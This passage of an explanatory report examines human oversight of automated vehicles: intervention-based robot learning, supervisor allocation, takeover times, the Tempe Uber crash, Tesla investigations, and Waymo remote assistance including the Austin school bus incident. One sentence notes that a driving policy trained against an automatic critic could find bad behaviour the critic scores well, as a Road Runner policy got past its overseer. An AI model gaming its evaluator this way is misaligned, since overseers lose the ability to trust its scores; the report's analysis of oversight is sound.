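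Li and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the expected failures during training, with later failures counting for less:

*V* ≤ [ε + κ + γε²*K*′ / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

Here ε limits the chance that the person's own action is unsafe, κ limits how often the person lets an unsafe action through, and *K*′ measures how wide a range of actions the person allows. With γ at 0.99, as in the experiments, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies everything by 100, so a one-in-a-thousand chance per step of missing an unsafe action adds 0.1 to the limit. The guarantee therefore depends on the person staying attentive at every step.

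Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that even experts make bad corrections when tired or distracted. They add a conventional driving model, based on the physics of traffic flow, and carry out whichever action has the higher estimated value, the model's or the person's. This is meant to keep the policy at least as good as the conventional model when human corrections get worse, but a person still has to watch.

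### Learning from interventions on real robots

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) tried a similar method on two real robots, one four-legged and the other a wheeled delivery robot, in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. The value function learns to give +1 to the person's action and −1 to the robot's action that it replaced, and the policy also copies the person directly. Training from scratch took 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about seven minutes of human supervision. The whole process, including computing time, took no more than 15 minutes.

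The delivery robot learned to move along a corridor 2.5 metres wide, using only colour and depth images. In 20 trials of each task, it always drove the length of the empty corridor and always stopped when someone suddenly appeared in front of it. It got past fixed obstacles in 85% of trials and past a walking person in 90%. Plain imitation, with a similar amount of human data, succeeded in 25% to 60% of trials, depending on the task. The four-legged robot learned to follow a person and succeeded in every trial, including those with sharp turns it had never seen in training.

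These results show that the approach works with real cameras and real people. Seven minutes was enough because an untrained robot, like the untrained Pong policy, makes mistakes constantly, so the figure is a poor guide to how long people would need to watch for rare dangers. Getting stuck or bumping into something on one pass in ten may be acceptable for a small robot in a corridor, but not for a car.

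In October 2026, *UniIntervene++* used a learned agent to do most of the intervening. The agent chooses which of three controllers moves a robot arm: the policy that is still learning, a controller that guides the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration, or a program of movements specific to the task. The agent learns from the task's rewards, minus a penalty for using either of the last two controllers. The policy also has to work without their help at intervals, so the agent always has recent evidence of what the policy can do alone. These periods get longer when the policy does well and shorter when it strays too far from the demonstrated path or a person has to step in for safety.

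Across five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the trained policies succeeded 89.67% of the time, and a person controlled the arm for 0.77% of the training steps. With HIL-SERL, an earlier method in which an operator makes the corrections, the policies succeeded 83.67% of the time, and a person controlled the arm for 54.03% of the steps. The policy still needed about as much help overall, since the person and the automatic controllers together moved the arm for 56% of the steps. But it became more independent with practice, and on one task its share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training.

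The 0.77% counts only the steps in which a person moved the arm, not the time someone spent standing by to override the system. Standing by was necessary mostly early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states. The automatic help also took human work to prepare. When the researchers removed the task-specific program on two tasks, success fell to zero on both. A car would need an equivalent program that could already get it out of trouble in traffic.

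### A few supervisors for many learners

A person who does not have to watch one robot all the time can help several. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied how to divide a few supervisors among many robots. The robots all run the same policy, so each correction improves all of them. The program gives every robot a priority score and sends each free supervisor to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping. Robots with a score of zero get no help, even if a supervisor is free.

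The scoring rule that worked best gives top priority to robots that have failed and need a reset, followed by robots whose policy is uncertain, and then robots that seem likely to fail soon. Early in training, the rule does not assign supervisors to reset failed robots, because a robot with a poor policy would soon fail again, and supervisors can teach more by demonstrating.

Hoque and colleagues measured the result as return on human effort:

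(*M* / *N*) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

for *M* supervisors and *N* robots. With 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors, their rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. The supervisors in that test were computer programs, which never get tired. In a test with four real robot arms and two people, the rule still came out ahead, but only by a small margin. One likely reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions. A policy that learns from them then looks uncertain in situations where it needs no help.

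At ten cars per supervisor, the 1,700 working years in the earlier estimate would fall to 170. But the method assumes that supervisors understand a robot's situation perfectly and can switch between robots instantly, and that the network adds no delay. These assumptions are hard to meet on a road. The measure is also based on completed tasks, so a failure lowers the score only through the time spent resetting the robot and the work it misses. Hoque and colleagues mention that a safety-critical system might aim to minimise failures instead. For cars that would be essential, and supervisors would have to step in before a car failed.

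### Simulation and fleet records instead of a live supervisor

Developers can do most of the training without a live supervisor by using simulation and records of past driving. Waymo uses both, and its Critic model picks out poor driving in the fleet's records. Training on these records resembles DAgger, because they contain situations that the policy itself got into. But DAgger relies on a human expert to label every situation, while here a model picks out the ones that need a better response. As in DAgger, nobody can step in while the policy collects this experience, so it must already be safe enough to drive alone.

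People can then review only the cases that the model selects. Suppose it flags one case per 1,000 miles and a reviewer spends five minutes on each. Waymo's four million miles a week would produce 4,000 cases and about 330 hours of work, which eight or nine full-time reviewers could handle. Watching every car live would take roughly 5,000 safety drivers. Both rates are guesses, but even if each were ten times too low, review would still need far fewer people. Reviewers can also pause a recording, so their reaction time no longer matters.

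The weak point is that the model may not flag some bad driving. Reviewers could check a random sample of the unflagged driving, but to find a fault that occurs once in 10,000 unflagged miles, they would have to review an average of 500 hours of driving at 20 miles an hour. Training against an automatic score can also make this problem worse, because a driving policy could find bad behaviour that the Critic scores well, much as the Road Runner policy got past its overseer.

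Simulation also has gaps. Peng and colleagues chose to train on real robots because noisy camera images and complex human behaviour are hard to simulate. Most research simulators avoid the image problem by leaving out cameras. In HACO's main experiments, the policy received exact distances to nearby vehicles in 240 directions, so it did not need to distinguish a child from a bin at the roadside. Fleet records contain real camera images and real pedestrians, but the people in them cannot react when the new policy drives differently.

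Developers can test a simulator by comparing it with real drives, as Waabi does for its realism score. Such tests cover only situations a real car has already driven through, so developers still rely on a safety driver to catch the remaining mistakes on real streets.

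## Why a person in the driver's seat often takes over too late

A safety driver who is watching the road may still have too little time to correct the car's mistake. In other cases there is enough time, but the driver has stopped paying attention. These failures need different remedies, because closer attention doesn't help a driver who has only half a second to act, and a driver engrossed in a phone will miss the mistake even with an extra second or two. Owners of cars with driver assistance have the same job as safety drivers, usually without any training.

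### How far a car travels during a takeover

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes a takeover as a chain of steps. The driver has to notice a warning or hazard, understand what is happening, decide what to do, move hands and feet to the wheel and pedals, and steer or brake. Takeover time runs from the start of the warning or hazard to the driver's first steering or braking. It does not include the car's response, which takes further time and distance.

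If a driver takes 5 to 8 seconds to take over at 30 metres per second (67 mph), the car travels 150 to 240 metres before the driver acts. Stopping from that speed with hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 64 metres. To stop in time, the driver would need the first sign of trouble 214 to 304 metres before the obstacle. At 30 mph, the car travels 67 to 107 metres in the same takeover time and needs only another 13 metres to stop.

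### What takeover experiments found

Most takeovers in experiments are faster than that. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical study, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator, often doing something else, such as reading or watching a film, while the car drives itself. Then the car requests a takeover, or a hazard appears, such as two crashed vehicles blocking the lane. The simulator records when the volunteer brakes or turns the wheel. Only five of the studies used a real car.

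The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each condition they tested. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The tasks varied widely. In one experiment, people had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car gave them a 60-second countdown, and they took nearly 20 seconds on average.

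Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds before the danger point, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. A driver who isn't in a hurry checks the mirrors and sits up properly before taking the wheel. Drivers with a slow average may therefore have been unhurried rather than unable to take over faster.

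Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives a better idea of what causes delay:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, compared with hands free | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby, compared with none | +0.49 s |
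| Looking at a fixed screen or similar task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request, compared with no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound, compared with a visual request only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each come from five or fewer studies. Holding a phone delays a takeover so much partly because the driver has to put it down. Moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the warning. Most of the studies also tested the same people several times, so many recorded takeovers came from people who had done one a few minutes before. Someone on a real road who has not needed to take over for months is more like a first-time participant, and probably about a second slower than a practiced one.

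The average take-over time is also a poor guide to crashes, which depend on the slowest drivers. Suppose drivers have 7 seconds to take over. If 100 drivers all take 4 seconds, nobody crashes. If 99 of them take 2 seconds and one takes 20, the average falls to about 2.2 seconds, but one driver crashes. Zhang and colleagues found that take-over times varied more in conditions where the average was longer (a correlation of 0.82), so the average gives some indication of how slow the slowest drivers might be. But they caution that real accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results cannot establish how much time is safe.

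The averages leave out some of the worst performances, because participants who did nothing before the collision had no takeover time to record. Several studies also found that drivers with little time reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Of two smaller reviews, one concluded that anything under 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other concluded that 10 seconds is adequate. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 210 metres in 7 seconds and 300 metres in 10.

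Takeover times measured in simulators may be too long or too short. Participants know they can't get hurt, which may make them slower, but they also know they are in an experiment and that something is likely to happen, which may make them faster.

### Failures that the car does not notice

In 486 of the 520 measurements, the car requested the takeover. It can do that only if it detects a problem, such as a failed sensor or a road that is about to leave the mapped area. If the software mistakes a pedestrian for an object that will not move, that error does not trigger a request, so the driver has to notice the danger unaided.

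When researchers varied only whether drivers received a request to take over, drivers were slower without one. Across all the studies, however, takeovers without a request were slightly faster on average, at 2.40 seconds compared with 2.75, probably because the studies without requests mostly involved level 2 driving, in which people were already supposed to be watching the road.

On a real road, the driver also has to work out whether the car will respond. Suppose a car at 30 metres per second approaches a stationary lorry, and the system normally brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared. It has to start braking 150 metres away. If it doesn't, the driver can still stop by braking hard, starting at least 64 metres away. That leaves the driver 86 metres, or 2.9 seconds, to notice that the car isn't braking and take over. An average takeover of 2.72 seconds would use all but about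 4 metres of that distance. The driver could brake sooner, but someone who brakes at every hazard in case the system misses it gets little benefit from the system.

### Why attention fades when little goes wrong

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and report the rare times it jumped twice as far. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it affects even people who are trying hard to concentrate. Supervising a good driving system is a similar task, because the driver must keep watching for something that almost never happens.

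Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial plants, described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then rely on people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring. Taking over from a failing machine may also require more skill than the ordinary work did, and automating that work leaves the operator with less practice. A driver who has let the car handle every routine mile may not have to steer again until an emergency.

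Drivers can also choose to look away because the system has always worked before, which researchers call automation complacency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash investigation that reviews the research, reports such complacency in industrial control rooms, air traffic control, aviation and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so improving the software can make the person supervising it more likely to miss a failure.

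The number of failures that get past the driver is the total number of failures multiplied by the share the driver misses. Suppose a system fails once every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 1% of the failures. In 100,000 miles it fails 100 times and the driver misses one. A better version fails once every 10,000 miles, but the driver has come to trust it and misses 10% of the failures. In 100,000 miles it fails 10 times and the driver still misses one, so the road is no safer even though the software is ten times more reliable.

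These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how quickly the share of failures that drivers miss rises as cars improve. That share cannot exceed 100%, so further improvement must eventually help. If a system fails once in ten million miles, the driver can miss at most one failure in that distance, even while asleep. The dangerous period comes earlier, when the system works well enough that people stop watching but still needs supervision. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with a system that fails once every 10,000 miles would meet a failure about every ten months.

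Professional supervisors also wait a long time between failures. Consumer Watchdog's figure for Waymo is one takeover every 19,234 miles, which is about 24 weeks of full-time driving at 20 miles an hour.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo SUV with an automated driving system, carried one safety driver, whose job was to watch the road with her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake. The road was dry and had street lighting.

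The investigators reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and video from a camera that faced the operator. Lidar is a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Was accelerating to 44 mph | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detected the pedestrian; the system classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
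| 5.2 | Lidar detected her; the system changed the class to "other" and predicted that she would stay still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", predicting that she would either stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Classified her as a bicycle and again placed her outside the car's path | Still looking down |
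| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in its lane, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly in its path, recognised an emergency and held back its braking | Still looking down |
| 1.0 | Continued to hold back braking | Looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control, at 39 mph | Began to steer left |

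The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a newly detected object.

When the system finally recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car did not alert her until the delay had ended. A second is much less than the average takeover time in experiments, so the delay could help only an operator who had already begun to react. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Hard braking could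 not, so the system planned a gentle slowdown instead of reducing the speed of the impact as much as possible.

The operator had been streaming video on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds straight. Even so, about 19 minutes before the crash, when the car sounded an alert that its system was switching off, she took control 3 seconds later. The alert before the crash sounded a fifth of a second before impact.

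An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash. The NTSB estimated that such a person would have had 2 to 4 seconds to begin responding. The shorter estimate starts when the car came out of a bend, 74 metres from the point of impact, and leaves 1.9 seconds before full braking had to begin. It appears to subtract the whole 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop, which is cautious, because a braking car covers less ground in that time than one that keeps its speed. A full stop would have taken about 21 metres, which leaves roughly 2.7 seconds. Both figures are close to normal takeover times, so an attentive operator could still have failed to stop in time. Even braking a little late would have reduced the impact and given the pedestrian more time to get clear.

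The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and called long periods of looking away a typical effect of automation complacency. Watching a video is a deliberate choice that vigilance decline alone doesn't explain, but Uber had made that choice easy. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, each car had only one operator, and supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing the operators. The NTSB listed the company's poor oversight and its failure to address complacency as contributing causes.

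Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the radars could interfere with one another. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision in 17 versions and slowing the car to below 10 mph in the other three. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left the factory system on and gradually removed the one-second delay.

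### What US regulators found about Tesla

Tesla sells driver assistance to people who supervise it alone, with no employer to check their recordings. Its two main systems are Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite the name, FSD is only level 2.

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas had hit stopped emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes that occurred between 2018 and August 2023 and attributed 13 deaths to misuse of the system, InsideEVs reported. It also blamed the design, describing a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024).

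In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot to add stronger controls against misuse. NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024. It concluded that the controls and warnings had in some circumstances been insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. The same day, it opened a second investigation, this one into whether the recall had fixed the problem.

The next major investigation concerned failures that the car did not detect. FSD relies on cameras, and sun glare, fog or dust can blind them. Tesla's software is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed by March 2026, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency had identified nine such crashes,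 one of them fatal. According to Tesla's own analysis, a newer version of the detection software might have made a difference in three of them.

NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage before it can demand a recall, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. In a July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that poor visibility was impairing the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It asked for the time between the last visibility alert and each crash, which would show how long the drivers had to take over. A driver who was watching might have noticed glare or dust without an alert, but would not necessarily have known that the cameras could no longer cope with it.

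Another investigation, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, covers FSD driving through red lights and into opposing lanes. When a car starts to run a red light, the driver has very little time to realize that it isn't going to stop. NHTSA started with 58 incidents and had 80 by December, according to Electrek (2026). Of these, 62 came from drivers' complaints, 14 from Tesla and 4 from news reports.

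In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes involving such systems since 2016, according to *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further fatal crashes from federal filings, parts of which the public cannot read.

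A system that was on during a crash did not necessarily cause it. In July 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the driver in one crash had overridden FSD. That month, NHTSA also closed a four-year-old investigation of 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking because it had found little danger to drivers (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

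We also cannot tell from crash counts whether supervised driving is safer than ordinary driving unless we know how far the cars drove, on what roads, and how often human drivers crash in the same conditions. Tesla maintains that FSD is far safer than a human driver. The Office of Senator Markey (2026), drawing on a Reuters investigation, called the company's statistics misleading and incomplete in a letter to NHTSA. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would provide part of the missing comparison. The agency also suspects that limits in Tesla's records led to an undercount of the poor-visibility crashes.

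### Whether drivers can stay attentive

Some researchers think people can supervise driving systems well if designers help them. Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT recorded Tesla owners' everyday driving for *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). The owners drove about 112,000 miles with Autopilot on, roughly a third of their total distance. The researchers concluded that these drivers stayed functionally vigilant, meaning they still noticed trouble and responded when necessary.

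This is good evidence that using driver assistance does not inevitably make people stop watching. But Autopilot at that time often needed help, so its drivers had regular practice and frequent reminders not to trust it completely. Research on complacency would predict that they stayed alert. The owners were also volunteers who knew cameras were recording them. And 112,000 miles is too short to measure rare lapses. In the earlier example, where one failure gets past the driver every 100,000 miles, a study of this size would record about one on average.

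In *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Fridman (2019) argues for building cars around this kind of cooperation. He thinks people are good drivers and automation should keep them involved. His prototype estimates where the driver is looking, what they are doing and how mentally busy they are, 30 times a second. It combines this with its view of the road to estimate the overall risk. It also shows the driver what its cameras have recognised and how certain it is, so that the driver can learn where it tends to fail. This could help with failures the car does not detect, since a driver might see that a pedestrian is missing from the display. But checking the display means looking away from the road, and Fridman describes a demonstration vehicle, not a trial that compares crash rates.

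Driver monitoring is the part of this idea that manufacturers have adopted most widely. Simple systems check for small forces on the steering wheel, which show that someone is holding it but not where they are looking. Others use a camera to track the driver's head or eyes and sound an alert if the driver looks away for too long. General Motors already used a head-tracking camera in its Super Cruise system in 2019.

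A camera that triggered an alert after 2 seconds of looking away from the road would have sounded about 4 seconds before the Tempe crash, perhaps early enough for the operator to look up and brake. It would also have sounded at least seven times in the previous three minutes, and Uber could have used those alerts to take her off the road. Keeping phones out of drivers' hands would help even if drivers paid no more attention. Holding a device adds 1.33 seconds to a takeover, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 40 metres.

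But a driver can satisfy a monitoring system without being ready to take over. Carrier Management (2022) reported that by June 2022, NHTSA had evidence that drivers in most of the Autopilot crashes under review had complied with Tesla's attention alerts. Those alerts relied largely on measuring force on the steering wheel, so complying with them does not show that the drivers had been looking at the road.

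Victor, Tivesten and colleagues found in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) that drivers can be watching the road and still fail to take over in time. On a test track, 76 people each supervised a highly reliable car for 30 minutes before it failed to respond to an obstacle, either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been explicitly warned about the system's limits. Still, 21 of the 76 hit the obstacle while looking at it. The researchers attributed these crashes to drivers expecting the car to deal with the obstacle.

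Better monitoring can therefore get drivers to watch the road more easily than it can change what they expect to happen. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers to take over, since new kinds of alert may save little time. They also recommend giving drivers more time to respond, using longer-range sensors or cars that exchange warnings with one another.

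## What remote assistants do, and how their advice goes wrong

When a driverless car's software can't interpret a situation, the car can slow down or stop and send a question to a remote assistant. The assistant usually has more time to respond than a safety driver would, and doesn't need to have been watching beforehand. But a wrong answer can be more dangerous than no answer, because it may set a stationary car moving into traffic.

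### Assistance, driving and monitoring

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of rules the state adopted in April 2026, distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving task in real time, while a remote assistant gives only information, advice or a new goal.

In continuous remote monitoring, a person watches video from one or more cars throughout the trip and has to notice danger unprompted. California counts a monitor who only tells a car to stop as an assistant, because its definition includes alerting the system that it should fall back to a minimal risk condition. But the job is closer to a safety driver's. The monitor's attention fades in the same way, and the video is also slightly delayed.

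Most developers describe their staff as assistants who wait for requests. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that the people supporting Aurora's driverless trucks can only give information or advice. If nobody answers a request, the truck should still be able to pull off the freeway safely. Interiano was replying to Edward Markey, a US senator who had questioned seven developers about their remote staff. Tesla replied that its operators watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when software assigns them to it. Zoox wrote that its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car requests help.

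### From the car's question to its decision

Waymo described the process most fully, in its own letter to Markey:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do this even when its software could confidently proceed alone.
2. A program assigns the request to a free assistant whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. Some questions are as simple as whether the cabin is clean, while others call for a path around an obstacle.
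3. The assistant looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path.
4. Meanwhile, the car keeps making its own decisions. It resolves the "vast majority" of requests before anyone answers.
5. If an answer does arrive in time, the software checks it against current conditions, then follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The assistant returns to the pool, and the next request may come from a different car.

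Waymo said the average time from request to answer was "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the assistant's thinking time. It gave no exact average and no figure for the slowest answers.

Waymo pointed to a video to show that its cars can overrule their remote assistants. In the video, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. If the connection fails, Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a place to pull over. Motional, another robotaxi developer, leaves a stopped car where it is if nobody can help it remotely, and may send staff to it.

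### Where advice comes close to driving

Suppose a car waiting at a traffic light sends a remote assistant a request to say whether the light is green. The assistant doesn't steer or brake, but California's definition of the driving task also includes recognising and classifying objects, which the assistant does by answering. The answer is a second opinion if the software can read the light itself, but it determines whether the car enters the junction if the software can't.

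The definition also includes planning manoeuvres and excludes only strategic choices such as the destination. An assistant who draws a path around a parked lorry is therefore doing something the rules count as part of driving. At Motional, the car proposes a plan, and the assistant approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's assistants can approve choices that take a car outside its pre-approved behaviour. The companies call this advice because the software still steers, controls the speed and watches for obstacles. The rules also allow that reading, because a remote driver must perform the driving task in real time.

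Waymo has also built a tool for a car that has stopped in a fast lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to creep forward out of the lane at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. Waymo doesn't regard this as remote driving. That depends largely on whether the car would stop by itself for someone who stepped in front of it, which Waymo did not explain.

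Tesla's operators can order similar short movements, which the company calls nudges. As a last resort, they can take direct control of a car that is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph, which is remote driving under any of these definitions.

### What the companies told Markey

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, summarises the replies and some later correspondence. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests means little because the cars resolve most of them alone. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now. These shares do not show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

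The frequency of requests matters because even rare mistakes add up. Suppose that Waymo's cars make one request per 100 miles and act on a human answer to one request in ten, and that one in a thousand of those answers is wrong. Over four million miles a week, the cars would make 40,000 requests and act on 4,000 answers, four of them wrong. All three rates are invented, because the companies have not published the real ones.

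Publishing only the number of requests could put pressure on companies to keep it low. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, warns in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) that a company under this pressure may build cars that don't ask for help when they should. He thinks a car should request help whenever that reduces risk, even if it makes the company's efficiency figures worse.

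Markey's office also objected to Waymo's use of staff abroad. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, and no other company in the inquiry had assistants overseas. Waymo replied that it trains these assistants in local road rules and leaves collisions and other complex events to a team in the United States.

### How far a car travels during the delay

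Most of the latency figures the companies supplied are for one direction, but the picture has to reach the remote assistant and the answer has to get back to the car. The table adds the two delays and converts the total into the distance the car travels in that time. The calculation uses the same delay for both directions, except for Motional, which gave separate figures.

| Company | One-way latency | Round trip | Distance at 30 mph | Distance at 67 mph |
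|---|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 200–280 ms | 2.7–3.8 m | 6–8 m |
| Waymo, US staff (median) | 150 ms | 300 ms | 4 m | 9 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | 380 ms | 5 m | 11 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 400 ms | 5.4 m | 12 m |
| Waymo, overseas staff (median) | 250 ms | 500 ms | 6.7 m | 15 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 666 ms | 9 m | 20 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 1,000 ms | 13 m | 30 m |

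Aurora and Tesla gave no figures, though Tesla is the company that allows remote driving. Motional's figures suggest that assuming equal times in each direction is only roughly right, probably because video takes longer to send than a short command.

Waymo argues that latency depends more on the route through the network than on distance, because its two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office replied that overseas staff are still 100 milliseconds slower. Light in an optical fibre takes about 55 milliseconds to cover the 11,000 kilometres between the Philippines and California, so distance could account for about half the difference.

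For remote assistance, these delays are small compared with the time a person takes to look and answer. If the whole exchange takes five seconds, a car that keeps moving at 30 mph travels 67 metres, only about 4 of them during the signal's round trip to Waymo's American staff. A faster connection would therefore make little difference, and what the car does while the person looks and answers matters much more.

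A remote driver has to correct the car continuously, but each correction is based on an old picture and arrives late, so the driver may overcorrect an error that has already changed. Markey's office cited 2019 research by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as suggesting that a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but did not specify whether that is the one-way or round-trip delay. If it is round-trip, Waymo's American connection would typically be at the limit already. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a comparable limit for remote assistance.

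Emergencies leave even less time. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second fails to brake for a stationary lorry, and a person in the driver's seat has 2.9 seconds to take over. With a half-second round-trip delay, a remote driver would have 2.4 seconds, which is less than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in experiments. At Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving, the car travels 2.2 metres in half a second, and hard braking stops it in another metre and a half. The limit removes most of the danger from latency, but it restricts remote driving to moving a stranded car out of the way.

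California now requires companies with driverless cars to include their average and maximum latency in the safety case, and the tests showing that the cars can handle it.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was travelling east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. A school bus on the other side had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop for a bus in this situation.

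According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, this time on the Waymo car's side of the road. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles, five of them ordinary passenger cars, passed the bus without a crash.

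Latency does not appear to have caused the mistake. The car was stationary and the bus was still displaying its signals when the car drove off, so the correct answer was "yes" throughout. Even a picture several seconds old should have shown the signals. Markey's office had asked whether a slow connection or an assistant without a US licence might explain the event. Both explanations are less likely because the assistant was in the United States, where Waymo's connections are faster.

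The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". Passing cars may have blocked the view, the video may have been unclear, or the assistant may have misread the question. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the other cars' passing prompted the request, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

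Whatever the explanation, the car had correctly stopped before a person's wrong answer led it to pass the school bus. In other cases, Waymo's cars had passed school buses because of a software fault, and NHTSA is examining whether a recall fixed it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

The car's ability to reject bad advice did not help, probably because nothing was in its way. Software can reject a path that leads into a cyclist it has detected, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer when it requested help because it was uncertain.

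One remedy would be to require a second assistant to confirm any answer that would cancel a cautious stop, while letting a single answer keep the car waiting. If each assistant got one such question in 100 wrong, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 times. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because both would be looking at the same pictures. The second check would take more staff time, but a car that has stopped for a school bus can usually wait a few more seconds.

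### The red light in San Francisco

A similar mistake in January 2024 came closer to causing an injury. A Waymo car stopped at a junction in San Francisco, then moved forward while the light was still red. It detected a moped crossing ahead and braked to a stop. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car without touching it. This account comes from Waymo's crash report to NHTSA (2024), which lists no injuries.

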